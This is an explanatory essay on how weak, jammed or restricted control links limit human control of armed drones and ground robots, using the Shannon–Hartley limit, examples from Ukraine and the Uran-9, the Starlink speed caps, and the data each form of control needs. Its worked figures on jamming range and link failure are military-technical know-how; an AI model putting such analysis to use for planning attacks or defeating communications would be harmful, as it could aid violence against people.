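# Limited communication bandwidth and human control of military robots

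## Control links, military robots and two kinds of targeting

A military robot is an uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel. Operators direct most armed ones over a control link, a two-way data connection that can weaken or break at any point in a mission, even in the last seconds before an attack. TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine’s FPV Drones* describes an attack in which this may have happened. A Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft whose pilot flies it through video goggles, flew at a car parked beside a road in a town or village. Serhii Sternenko, the activist who posted the footage, presented the drone as automated. TWZ's reporter thought the claim overblown and suspected something simpler, an autopilot that held the drone on course after its connection to the pilot had degraded or broken.

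Suppose the pilot's picture starts to break up while the car is still some way ahead. Someone has to decide whether the drone may attack, based on what the camera has already shown. They must judge whether the car is the enemy's and whether anybody has walked up to it since the last clear frame. The pilot can break off the attack, or continue and accept that nobody may be able to call the drone back.

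### What passes over the link

The operator sends commands to the robot, which sends back pictures and status reports (position, speed, remaining battery or fuel). *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), an account of six months as a volunteer on a drone team in the Donbas, describes a cheap drone with a receiver for the pilot's inputs from a control panel and a transmitter that sends the camera's picture to the goggles. Either link can fail alone. If the drone stops receiving commands, the pilot can still see the video but can't steer. If only the video fails, the pilot can still steer but can't see where the drone is going. Jajcay's drones had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, so the pilot flew by the video, his knowledge of the ground and a navigator's spoken directions. Losing the video left him very little to navigate by.

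The data rate of a link is the number of bits it carries each second. Its channel width is the range of radio frequencies it occupies, measured in hertz. Its latency is the delay between sending a message and receiving it. Engineers use "bandwidth" to mean channel width. Other things being equal, a wider channel carries more bits per second, so in everyday speech the word has come to mean the data rate.

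A 2018 C4ISRNET article by the defence journalist Kelsey Atherton gives an example of the everyday usage. It quotes the analyst Paul Scharre on CODE, a US research programme for drones that work together under jamming. The developers were to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander. Scharre called this bandwidth and estimated that it might carry a snapshot of a military object every two seconds, which allows about 100 kilobits, or 12 kilobytes, per picture.

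Latency is separate from bandwidth, so a link can carry a lot of data and still deliver all of it late. If the picture takes one second to reach the pilot, a car moving at 60 kilometres an hour is about 17 metres ahead of where it appears.

### How much a person controls

Control is tightest under teleoperation, in which a person continuously steers the robot using its video feed. An FPV drone pilot picks out the target by eye and flies the drone into it, so the pilot needs an unbroken connection for the whole flight.

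Under human approval, a person no longer steers the weapon but must still approve each target before an attack. Some robotic sentry guns work this way. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that such a gun detects and tracks a target by itself, then hands over to a control centre where a person decides whether to fire.

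With a human veto, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it in time. The difference from requiring human approval matters most when the communication link fails, because a weapon that needs approval then holds its fire, while one subject only to a veto attacks. Systems that protect vehicles from incoming rockets come close to having a human veto, since they fire on their own and the operator can switch them off. But they probably fire too quickly for the operator to veto individual shots.

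Even with more time, a veto may be of little use, because people are poor at watching a machine that usually works. In two incidents in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries hit friendly forces. Boulanin and colleagues attribute both to operators who could not regain their understanding of the situation fast enough. The commander in charge afterwards described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

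At the loosest level of control, people set limits before launch and have no say afterwards. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes a hypothetical future air-to-air missile for use where communications do not work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then searches for a target with image-recognition software. Nobody can overrule it. Before launch, people can still control the type of target, the area, the length of the search, and whether to use the weapon at all where civilians may be present.

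Horowitz, following US policy, calls a weapon autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose and attack targets with no more help from a person. This definition includes weapons under human veto, since the operator can intervene but does not have to. Boulanin and colleagues describe the difficulty with all such weapons as the user not knowing exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where, when activating it.

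Terminal guidance is hard to place in this order. It is onboard steering in the last part of the flight towards a target a person has already chosen, and Ukrainian and Russian forces both use it to finish attacks after the link is lost. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, Pavlov and Hunder (2025) interviewed a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, who said he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without such help. Ukraine holds that a human must make any decision to strike. Once the link is lost, that decision stands for the rest of the flight, and an abort command, a message that cancels or diverts an attack under way, may never arrive.

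Mex said his system had been trained on images of cars, motorcycles and other objects, and that if he set a point two or three kilometres from a car during the approach, it would adjust to the car. How much a person chose that particular car probably depends on what the pilot could see when he set the point, which is unclear from the interview.

Many officials describe these grades as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomy in weapons in 2023, wants to drop the phrase because it suggests continuous oversight, which many ordinary guided weapons have never had. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgement", which a commander can exercise before launch. Boulanin and colleagues think live supervision, with the power to intervene, is also necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings.

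The two positions are closer than they look. Horowitz's easy cases are missiles and aircraft that hunt enemy aircraft, and he concedes that an autonomous tank would need a good deal of human oversight. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a user may sometimes rely on limits set in advance for objects that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles. The remaining dispute is mostly about cluttered ground where soldiers and civilians mix, which is also where radio links tend to be worst.

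### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

How much a force needs from the control link during an attack depends partly on how much it has decided beforehand. Military staffs sort attacks into two categories by the time available. US joint doctrine once called them "planned" and "immediate", but a revision of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication (JP) 3-60* renamed them "deliberate" and "dynamic".

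In deliberate targeting, staffs plan and approve attacks on known targets before the mission. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* treats targeting as deliberate when there is time to add the target to a plan or to the air tasking order, the daily document that assigns aircraft to missions. Work on each order usually begins 72 to 96 hours ahead. The publication gives the example of a bridge that ground commanders want destroyed at a set time to trap an enemy force. Before any aircraft takes off, analysts can study the bridge, choose a suitable weapon and estimate the damage to whatever is nearby.

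Dynamic targeting covers targets that a force finds too late for that process, or whose circumstances change after it. The same bridge can become a dynamic target if the enemy moves faster than expected and is about to cross, because the commander may want it destroyed immediately. The work is essentially the same, according to the U.S. Air Force, but staffs may have to complete it in minutes, and they do much of it while the aircraft are already flying.

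As the bridge shows, deliberate and dynamic targeting do not correspond to fixed and moving targets, and the U.S. Air Force expressly warns against treating them as if they did. Some attacks involve both kinds of targeting. Planners may watch a building that becomes a target only when a certain person or piece of equipment arrives, and have a mission ready for that moment. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, classes such "on-call" targets as deliberate in their planning and normally dynamic in their execution. It also has a third category, combat engagement, for action too immediate for either process. The drone attack on the parked car could be combat engagement or dynamic targeting, depending on how the brigade found the car and who approved the strike. In the best conditions, Jajcay's own sorties took about 15 minutes from request to impact, which leaves time for some checking but not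 for days of analysis.

Planning an attack in advance does not remove the need for a control link either, because a target's status can change after someone activates the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of a bridge, which, unlike a warship, is not military by nature. A force that attacks a bridge using day-old information may therefore still need someone to watch it during the attack.

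International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, binds attackers however little time they have. They must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and attack only the former. They must not carry out an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians. NATO requires a legal assessment of these points before any engagement. Rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when and how its members may use weapons, can impose further limits.

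### From open skies to jamming

For years, link quality was a secondary concern for the forces that flew most armed drones. Atherton called remotely piloted aircraft "an anomaly of open skies". American drone campaigns took place where there were no hostile aircraft and little interference with the radio spectrum, so pilots in Nevada could directly control aircraft on the other side of the globe. He did not expect these conditions to last, and in 2018 he named Syria as a place where they were already absent.

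Engineers had seen the difficulty much earlier. The National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005) summarises a November 2004 workshop at which Charles Shoemaker of the US Army Research Laboratory listed a lower data rate among the reasons for giving robots more autonomy, along with better survival and the hope that one person could control several machines. Participants also noted that ground robots need more detailed imagery than aircraft do, and that limited bandwidth restricted the detail they could send to their operators. In the wars of the time, limited bandwidth seldom made it necessary to give aircraft more autonomy.

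The front in Ukraine became the standard case of a contested environment, an area where an enemy can jam, intercept or attack communications. Both sides began to use FPV drones in late 2022, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a US research organisation, and both began to jam them by drowning out the control link with radio signals. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* puts the number of jammers along the front in the tens of thousands.

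Jajcay recorded that enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of his own team's sorties and that 43 per cent hit the intended target. If he also counted the missions that the team refused beforehand because of weather, technical faults or interference, the success rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent. These figures come from one team in one sector of heavy fighting in 2024 and 2025, flying drones with unencrypted analogue radios, and he adds that his commanders sometimes ordered flights into areas where jammers were almost certainly operating. They are therefore a poor guide to the losses of a better-equipped force, but they do show that a team that depends on teleoperation loses missions to a weak link, some of them before takeoff.

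Armed forces elsewhere now plan for the same conditions. The U.S. Air Force tells its personnel to expect adversaries to be able to deny or degrade communications, and wants commanders at every level to be able to make decisions when cut off from their superiors.

A force with a weak link can loosen human control so that its weapons need less frequent contact with operators. It can also keep tighter control and fly fewer or slower missions, or get a better link by spending more money, using more equipment or accepting more exposure to the enemy. Described this way, the choice seems to be a tradeoff between military effect and civilian safety, in which the data rate determines how much of one the force must give up for the other.

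That picture depends on three assumptions that need testing. The first is that closer control always requires much more data. Sending a yes or no takes very few bits, and most of the bandwidth may go to the information on which a person bases the answer. The second is that people who see more will harm fewer civilians, which depends as much on how they behave under pressure as on the radio link. The third is that the decisive human judgement happens at the far end of the link, in the final minutes. For a bridge on a target list, much of that judgement may have taken place days earlier in an office.

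## What limits the data rate of a control link

The same ceiling on the data rate applies to everything a control link carries, from a yes or no to live video. Claude Shannon worked it out in the 1940s, building on earlier work by Ralph Hartley, and engineers call the result the Shannon–Hartley limit:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the highest data rate, in bits per second, at which a receiver can recover a message with almost no errors. B is the channel width in hertz. S is the power of the wanted signal at the receiver, and N is the power of everything else the receiver picks up in the same channel, such as natural static, noise from its own circuits and other people's transmissions. S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio, so a value of 100 means the signal has 100 times the power of the noise. The base-2 logarithm is the power 2 must be raised to to get the number in brackets.

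A channel 1 megahertz (one million hertz) wide can carry at most about 6.7 megabits per second at a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. When signal and noise are equally strong, the limit is 1 megabit per second. When the noise is ten times as strong as the signal, the limit is 138 kilobits per second. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.032, it is about 45 kilobits per second, just under the 50 that the developers of CODE were to count on. A link can therefore work when the noise is much stronger than the signal, but only at a very low data rate.

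Extra power helps a weak link proportionally far more than a strong one. Doubling the signal-to-noise ratio from 100 to 200 adds about 1 megabit per second to the original 6.7, while doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly doubles the data rate. In open air, received power falls with the square of the distance, so a robot that goes twice as far away receives a quarter of the signal. A link that starts at a ratio of 100 then loses about 2 of its 6.7 megabits per second, while one that starts at 0.1 loses nearly three quarters of its data rate.

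Real links carry less data than Shannon's limit allows. The limit assumes steady, random noise and ideal error-correcting codes, and the best codes work on long blocks of data that a pilot can't wait for. Radios also use some of their bits for addressing and error correction, and the signal strength varies as the robot moves. Cheap analogue video radios, like those on Jajcay's drones, don't send bits. Their picture gradually fills with snow as the signal-to-noise ratio falls, whereas a digital picture tends to freeze or disappear.

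### Enemy jamming

A jammer increases N by the amount of its power that reaches the receiver, so a weak jammer nearby can do more harm than a strong one far away. Suppose a pilot's transmitter and a jammer have equal power and stand 11 kilometres apart on open ground, and a drone flies from the transmitter towards the jammer. If the jammer is the only source of noise, the maximum data rate for commands to the drone changes as follows.

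| Distance from pilot | Distance from jammer | Signal-to-noise ratio at the drone | Limit for a 1 MHz channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 10 km | 100 | 6.7 Mbit/s |
| 5.5 km | 5.5 km | 1 | 1 Mbit/s |
| 8.4 km | 2.6 km | about 0.1 | about 138 kbit/s |
| 9.3 km | 1.7 km | about 0.03 | about 45 kbit/s |

If the jammer protects the target, the command link is at its worst in the last part of the flight.

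Video travels the other way, from the drone to a receiver beside the pilot, which stays 11 kilometres from the jammer. If the drone could transmit as strongly as the jammer, its picture would still arrive slightly stronger than the jamming from 9.3 kilometres away. A small drone usually has much less power, and video needs many more bits than steering commands. This may explain why, according to Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war*, interference with the control signals has not broken Ukraine's small-drone fleet, while video transmission remains an acute weakness for both sides. He found Russian jammers much better at flooding a wide band with noise than at deceiving a drone with false signals.

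Treating a jammer as noise is a simplification. A jammer that targets the part of a signal that keeps two radios synchronised can disrupt the link more than random noise of the same power, and a receiver that can predict the jamming signal can remove some of it.

A jammer of fixed power also puts less power into each channel when it has to cover more of them. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025), drones in 2023 used a few standard frequencies, and as each side built jammers for those, pilots moved to others. By August 2025, the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov was reporting that Russian drones in a single sector used several bands.

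It is hard to know how many drones jamming stops, because most figures come from people with a stake in them. Jajcay's 31 per cent is unusual because it gives losses as a share of flights. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days* gives a more recent count, apparently from the summer of 2026. The jamming operators of Ukraine's 413th Regiment claimed 646 FPV drones and 50 of the larger Molniya type, or about 37 a day. This shows how common jamming is, but the loss rate can't be calculated without the number of drones that got through.

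Two much-quoted percentages are worse guides to how often jamming breaks a drone's control link than they appear. In The EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*, a Russian anti-drone commander with the call sign Turok claims that only 10 in 100 Ukrainian drones reach their target. The headline attributes the other 90 to jamming, but Turok also blamed differences in altitude. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* gives a figure that apparently dates from late 2024 and concerns Shahed-type drones. Most of these flew to fixed coordinates by satellite navigation and had no control link, so jammers mainly attacked their navigation. A loss rate for teleoperated drones along the whole front in 2026 does not seem to be public.

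### Terrain and the horizon

Turok said that a pilot who launches from low ground loses contact once the drone passes behind higher ground, unless another aircraft relays the signal. The radio waves that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, and hills and walls weaken or block them. Even on flat land, the curve of the Earth limits their range. The horizon is about 5 kilometres away for an antenna two metres above the ground and about 113 kilometres away for an aircraft at 1,000 metres.

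Ground robots are therefore affected most, and in a town they can lose line of sight to their operator at the first corner. The best-known case is the Uran-9, a Russian tracked robot the size of a small tank with a 30 mm cannon, which Russia tested in Syria. Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, summarises an April 2018 conference talk by Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at a Russian Defence Ministry institute. The designers had intended operators to control the robot from up to 3 kilometres away. Operators managed 300 to 500 metres among low-rise buildings in Syria. They lost control for up to a minute on 17 occasions and for up to an hour and a half on two more.

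Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* reports the same range and number of failures, and describes the range as an average measured from a forward command post. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* gives a range of 300 to 400 metres and attributes the lost contact to hills, buildings and other terrain. It adds that an operator's vehicle so close behind the robot is likely to come under fire, which defeats much of the purpose of using a robot.

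These accounts seem to rest on Anisimov's talk alone, and Bendett adds "if true". But Anisimov, a Defence Ministry researcher, had no obvious reason to invent faults in his own army's equipment. The accounts do not give the hours of operation, so the 19 losses of control could have happened once a day or once an hour. Even with a perfect link, the Uran-9 would have been a poor weapon, because it could fire its cannon only when stationary and could not identify targets beyond 2 kilometres.

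Anisimov expected combat robots to be unable to take an effective part in fighting for another 10 to 15 years. Ukraine has had some success with ground robots sooner than that. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), a Greek article that draws on the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, attributes this success to mobile satellite terminals. A terminal on a robot's roof needs a view of the sky, so a building between the robot and its operator interferes much less than it would with a direct radio link.

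### Crowded channels and enemy listeners

A force can run short of data rate even without enemy interference, because its robots must share the available frequencies with soldiers' voice radios, intelligence sensors, targeting data and medical evacuation. Ted Maciuba, then deputy director of robotics requirements at the US Army's Futures Command, makes this point in Breaking Defense's *Army robotics official* (2022). Most of the army's robots were teleoperated at the time, and he thought soldiers would be "hard pressed" to control several at once.

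Under the Shannon–Hartley limit, ten robots that take turns on the 1 megahertz channel with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 can each average at most 670 kilobits per second. If all ten transmit at once with equal strength and each receiver treats the other nine signals as noise, the ratio falls to about 0.11 and each robot gets about 150 kilobits per second. Taking turns therefore gives each robot more than four times the data rate, but this is difficult to coordinate when several units or armies use the same band and do not know one another's plans. Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, told Atherton in 2018 that he expected future battlefields to suffer from both congestion and effective enemy interference.

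Operators impose some of the limits themselves to avoid being located. Anyone within range can pick up a transmission and, with receivers in two or more places, find its source. Encryption hides the content of a message but not the transmitter. A drone crew discovered a few kilometres from the front can come under artillery or drone attack within minutes. Video sent from the robot can reveal the robot's position in the same way, and if the video is unencrypted and analogue, the enemy may be able to watch it.

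Crews can reduce the risk by transmitting less often, using less power, placing the antenna some distance from where they sit, or at times not transmitting at all. Cutting transmitter power to a tenth reduces the limit from 6.7 to 3.5 megabits per second if the original signal-to-noise ratio was 100, and from 1 megabit to 138 kilobits per second if it was 1. Crews whose links are already weak therefore lose a larger share of their data rate when they cut power, and a commander who orders them to stay hidden may also be limiting how much of the target they can see.

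### Latency

More power or a wider channel cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are about 35,800 kilometres up, so a message relayed through one travels at least 71,600 kilometres, which takes 0.24 seconds. The drone's video takes that long to reach the pilot and the pilot's command takes as long to return, so nearly half a second passes even if the pilot reacts instantly. A car moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 8 metres in that time. This delay matters to someone steering a drone by hand into a moving car, but not to someone approving an attack on a bridge.

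Satellites in low orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, reduce the minimum delay for one hop to a few milliseconds. Processing, compression and ground networks add further delay, often more than the signal's travel time. Jamming can also add delay before the link fails completely, because many digital radios resend damaged messages.

Latency is far worse under water. Radio barely penetrates the sea, so a submerged vessel without a cable normally communicates by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. A message takes about 6.7 seconds to travel 10 kilometres, so a question and its answer take more than 13 seconds.

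The data rate is low too. Commercial acoustic modems carry from a few hundred bits to about ten kilobits per second over several kilometres, and tens of kilobits per second over a few hundred metres. A 12-kilobyte picture, the size that Scharre's estimate for CODE allowed, would take about 10 seconds to send at 10 kilobits per second. If the vessel is 10 kilometres away, the operator would have the whole picture nearly 17 seconds after the camera took it, and by then a ship moving at 20 knots would have travelled about 170 metres. An operator can't steer an underwater attack by hand over such a link, but could approve a target if it would still be there when the answer arrived.

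### When a company owns the link

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, avoids several of these limits. According to a Reuters explainer, *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?*, it has more than 11,000 satellites in low orbit, and its receivers are largely impervious to jamming. The Lowdown Blog (2026) describes a Russian system, mounted on six trailers, for jamming the receivers, though how well it works is unclear. Ukrainian pilots have used the military version, Starshield, to guide drones into moving trucks and trains far behind the front, but this makes them dependent on whoever can change the service's settings.

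Early in 2026, Russian forces began fitting Starlink terminals to large numbers of drones, which let them control attacks deep in the Ukrainian rear. Ukraine's Defence Ministry asked Elon Musk for help, and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that within a week any terminal in Ukraine moving faster than 72 kilometres an hour lost its connection. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) that SpaceX's blocking of Russian users on 1 February was already weakening long-range Russian attacks on supply routes. It also noted that Russian forces were looking for substitutes, including drones that relay signals to one another.

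Ukrainian units could still connect at high speed through special military accounts, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). On the night of 14 October, those connections began to fail too, without warning. The speed at which they failed ranged from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, depending on the unit. One drone battalion at first blamed the weather, but its crews worked out the problem in time to warn others not to take off. Other units lost drones worth millions of dollars.

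The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian corps whose drones lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds while flying at 110 to 120 kilometres an hour. In that time they would have flown 300 to 670 metres with nobody able to steer them or call them off. Units cancelled some missions.

The speed cap soon settled at about 160 kilometres an hour. The Shannon–Hartley limit does not account for such a rule. Under the cap, a ground robot could have kept its full data rate while a fast interceptor drone had none, regardless of the noise around either. A unit with a fast drone could fly it more slowly, find another link, use onboard guidance for the last stretch, or keep the drone on the ground.

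The measured effect on air defence was small. *Here's how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine's defenses* (Cybernews, 2026) reports that, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine's interception rate for Russian jet-powered drones fell from 77 to about 74 per cent between 14 and 24 October. A drop this small over eleven days could be chance. The figure also leaves out the attack missions that units cancelled.

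It took ten days to learn who was responsible, and the answer is still disputed. Musk at first said the US government owned and controlled Starshield, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the decision belonged to SpaceX. Reuters, citing officials, traced the order to the White House, and the Wall Street Journal traced it to Musk personally. Musk acknowledged on 24 October that his company had slowed the service, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026). His reason, reported in The Korea Times' *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal; Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026), was that Ukraine had broken the terms of service by using Starlink for "offensive drone strikes". Beskrestnov, now a presidential adviser, replied that Ukraine was physically unable to use Starlink for long- and medium-range attack drones. That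 is hard to reconcile with the many reports of Starshield on medium-range drones, unless he meant only the civilian service.

The same day, Ukraine's Defence Ministry recorded stable connections at speeds above 400 kilometres an hour, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield operations restored to speeds of more than 400 km/h*. But on 13 November, Bellini (2026) reported in *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine* that the Ukrainian military was facing the limits again. Denys Sienik, a Ukrainian diplomat in Washington, said that they applied in occupied territory and along the line of contact, where Ukraine has its first chance to intercept incoming drones. He also said that neither SpaceX nor the Pentagon had given a reason, according to UA.News' *US senators call for investigation into Starshield restrictions for Ukraine*. Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Thom Tillis demanded the records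 and asked who had approved the limits. In October, Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked the Pentagon how far American forces rely on Starlink.

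## What each form of human control has to transmit

At 50 kilobits per second, the data rate CODE's developers were to assume, an abort command takes a few thousandths of a second to send, while one second of high-definition video takes more than a minute. A weak link can therefore make one form of human control impossible and hardly affect another, depending on how much data each has to send and how soon it must arrive.

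In the table below, only the snapshot size comes from a published estimate, which Scharre made and Atherton reported. The other sizes are rough calculations, and sizes in real systems vary widely.

| Message | Direction | Approximate size | Time to send at 50 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second of high-definition video | Robot to person | 3.3 megabits | 66 seconds |
| One second of small, slow video | Robot to person | 180 kilobits | 4 seconds |
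| Detailed photograph | Robot to person | 8 megabits (1 megabyte) | 160 seconds |
| Low-resolution snapshot | Robot to person | 100 kilobits (12.5 kilobytes) | 2 seconds |
| Text report with coordinates | Robot to person | 1.6 kilobits | 0.03 seconds |
| Approval of one target | Person to robot | 250 bits | 0.005 seconds |
| Abort command | Person to robot | 250 bits | 0.005 seconds |

High-definition video of 1,280 by 720 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel and 30 pictures a second, comes to 664 megabits per second before compression. Good compression reduces that by a factor of roughly 200, because most of each picture repeats the one before. The small video has 320 by 240 pixels and ten pictures a second, and it compresses less well because consecutive pictures differ more. The text report is 200 characters long, enough for a location, a time and a few words such as "two trucks, stationary,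 nobody visible".

An approval could in principle be a single bit, but the message also identifies the weapon and the target, sets when the approval expires, and proves that the sender has the authority to give it.

### Commands and evidence

The snapshot takes 400 times as many bits as the approval, and a second of high-definition video takes about 13,000 times as many. Over CODE's link, a commander could approve 200 targets a second but receive only one small picture every two seconds. The link could easily prevent a commander from knowing what they were approving, though it would hardly ever block the approval itself.

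Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that people control a moral decision only if they have enough time and information to make it. Without these, they consider a person's approval worthless and say the person becomes a scapegoat for faults in the system's design. Their example is a self-driving car that suddenly hands a difficult situation on the motorway back to its driver.

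Teleoperation needs the most data, nearly all of it for video. The pilot's steering commands take only 2.2 kilobits per second (four stick positions of 11 bits each, sent 50 times a second), about 1/1,500 of what high-definition video needs.

For each target, human approval requires sending one batch of evidence to the human and one short answer back. If the target doesn't move, the evidence can arrive slowly, or in pieces between interruptions.

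A human veto needs the same evidence as human approval, but by a deadline. Suppose a weapon announces a target and attacks ten seconds later unless somebody objects. At 50 kilobits per second, the link can deliver five snapshots in that time, and the fifth arrives just as the weapon attacks. If the weapon needed a person's approval to attack, that person could wait for more snapshots. A usable veto may therefore need a higher data rate than approval does, even though it is the looser form of control. A nominal veto needs almost no data, because the weapon attacks whether or not any pictures arrive.

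An abort command is as short as an approval, but the person sending it usually needs a recent picture to decide that the attack should be stopped. The command also has to reach the weapon near the target, where jamming is often strongest. Because it is so short, it can get through jamming that would make video impossible. Under the Shannon–Hartley limit, a 1 megahertz channel could carry a 250-bit message in 2.5 seconds even if the noise were about 14,000 times as strong as the signal. Practical radios need a much stronger signal than that, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would travel about 70 metres in those 2.5 seconds.

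### Keeping a robot stable

A teleoperated robot may also need constant corrections to stay upright. For example, a quadcopter soon tips over if its motors all run at a fixed speed. The data-rate theorem, a result in control theory, gives the number of bits a remote controller needs to prevent this.

Take a drone whose tilt changes in short, equal steps of time:

x(t+1) = λx(t) + u(t)

Here x is the tilt, u is the controller's correction, and λ is the factor by which the tilt would grow in one step without a correction. If |λ| is greater than 1, the tilt is unstable. Suppose the controller knows only that the tilt lies within a range one degree wide. One step later, that range is |λ| degrees wide. A message of R bits can identify which of 2^R equal slices of the range contains the tilt, which reduces the uncertainty to |λ|/2^R degrees. The uncertainty shrinks only if 2^R is greater than |λ|,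 that is, if R is greater than log₂|λ|.

A robot can be unstable in several independent ways, which engineers call unstable modes. The requirements then add up:

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|, summed over every mode with |λᵢ| > 1

*Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) states that the critical data rate depends only on the product of the unstable growth factors, whose logarithm is the sum above. Stable modes need no bits because their errors die out on their own. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), researchers have proved versions of the theorem under various assumptions, the simplest of which concern linear systems and noiseless links.

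Keeping a drone level takes very little data. If its tilt doubles every tenth of a second and each step lasts that long, λ is 2 and the controller needs just over one bit per step, or ten bits per second. A drone that tips both forwards and sideways at that rate needs about 20 bits per second. CODE's 50 kilobits per second would be enough for thousands of such drones.

Delay is the bigger problem. If the tilt kept doubling for the nearly half a second that a geostationary link takes there and back, an error of one degree would grow to about 30. Noise is another problem because the controller may misread a message and make the wrong correction, leaving the real error to grow until a later message puts it right. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization of a linear system over a noisy communication link* therefore uses a stricter measure than the ordinary capacity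 of a link. Under this measure, as more messages arrive, the probability of a mistake about an old message must fall fast enough to keep up with the growth of the error.

Designers avoid sending stabilizing corrections over the operator's link by putting the controller on the robot. A small drone's flight controller reads its motion sensors and adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second without using the link. Terminal guidance also runs on board and steers the final approach. Neither system determines whether the car ahead belongs to the enemy or has someone in it. The data-rate theorem sets no minimum data rate for that judgement, because it concerns errors that grow at a known rate, and mistaking a farmer for a soldier is not such an error.

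In *Canonical instabilities of autonomous weapons under fog-of-war constraints*, Wallace nevertheless tries to extend the theorem to such mistakes. He argues that a fully autonomous weapon that receives too little information about its surroundings will fail suddenly and end in a state where "all possible targets are enemies". This would be a serious finding if it held, because there would be little gradual loss of accuracy to warn commanders.

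The original theorem doesn't prove Wallace's claim. It shows that a tilt, or some other physical quantity, grows out of control below a certain data rate. Applying it to recognition requires assuming that recognition errors also compound, and measuring how quickly. It is also unclear why a failing weapon would count everything as an enemy. A designer can program a weapon to hold fire when its confidence is low, and too little information would then lead it to attack nothing. Wallace's warning is worth testing on real recognition software in poor conditions, but his formal argument is weak evidence about any particular weapon. He also points out that skilled people operating complex weapons have repeatedly hit their own side, so his argument doesn't guarantee that adding an operator would help.

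### Slow, late and partial pictures

Experiments on operators give a better idea of what a person needs from a link. In the early 1960s Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell had people work a mechanical hand whose movements lagged up to about three seconds behind their own. The participants soon began to make a small movement, wait to see the result, and make another. They could still do the task accurately, but longer delays made them slower. The operator of a slow ground robot can work this way. A drone pilot can do so while the drone hovers, but not while it chases a car.

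Much shorter delays matter in fast work. In an experiment Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware published in 1993, eight volunteers used a mouse to move a cursor onto targets on a screen, and the cursor responded between 8 and 225 milliseconds late. At the longest delay, movements took 64 per cent more time than at the shortest, and the volunteers missed more than three times as often. A one-way signal through a geostationary satellite takes slightly longer than 225 milliseconds. The sample was small, but the effect on a drone pilot could well be larger, because a drone's momentum makes it harder to steer than a cursor.

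Jessie Chen and Jennifer Thropp reviewed about 50 studies of low frame rates in 2007. For many tasks, people performed well at around 15 pictures a second and often acceptably at around ten, though the threshold depended on the task and on what the video showed. A force can therefore drop somewhat below the usual 25 or 30 pictures a second without much harm to the pilot's steering. It saves less bandwidth than it might expect, because pictures further apart in time have less in common and compress less well. CODE's link carries one snapshot every two seconds, a thirtieth of the 15-a-second threshold, which is too slow for steering by eye.

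Ground robots have more to show their operators, including ditches, wires and gaps that may be too narrow for the robot. Pace, Cogan and colleagues (2014), in *Technologies for low-bandwidth high-latency unmanned ground vehicle control*, describe robots that build a detailed three-dimensional model of their surroundings from laser scanners and cameras. The model is too large to send in real time, so the robot sends a condensed version, which the operator uses to drive. Pace and colleagues expect even this method to fail if the link gets bad enough, and in the worst case the force loses the vehicle.

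Frame rate matters less for approving a target. A single still may be enough to recognise a parked tank, though it is much less useful for working out what people are doing. A photograph can show a man with a long object on his shoulder, but it may take a minute of watching to see that he is carrying pipes to a building site.

### Recognising a tank and recognising a fighter

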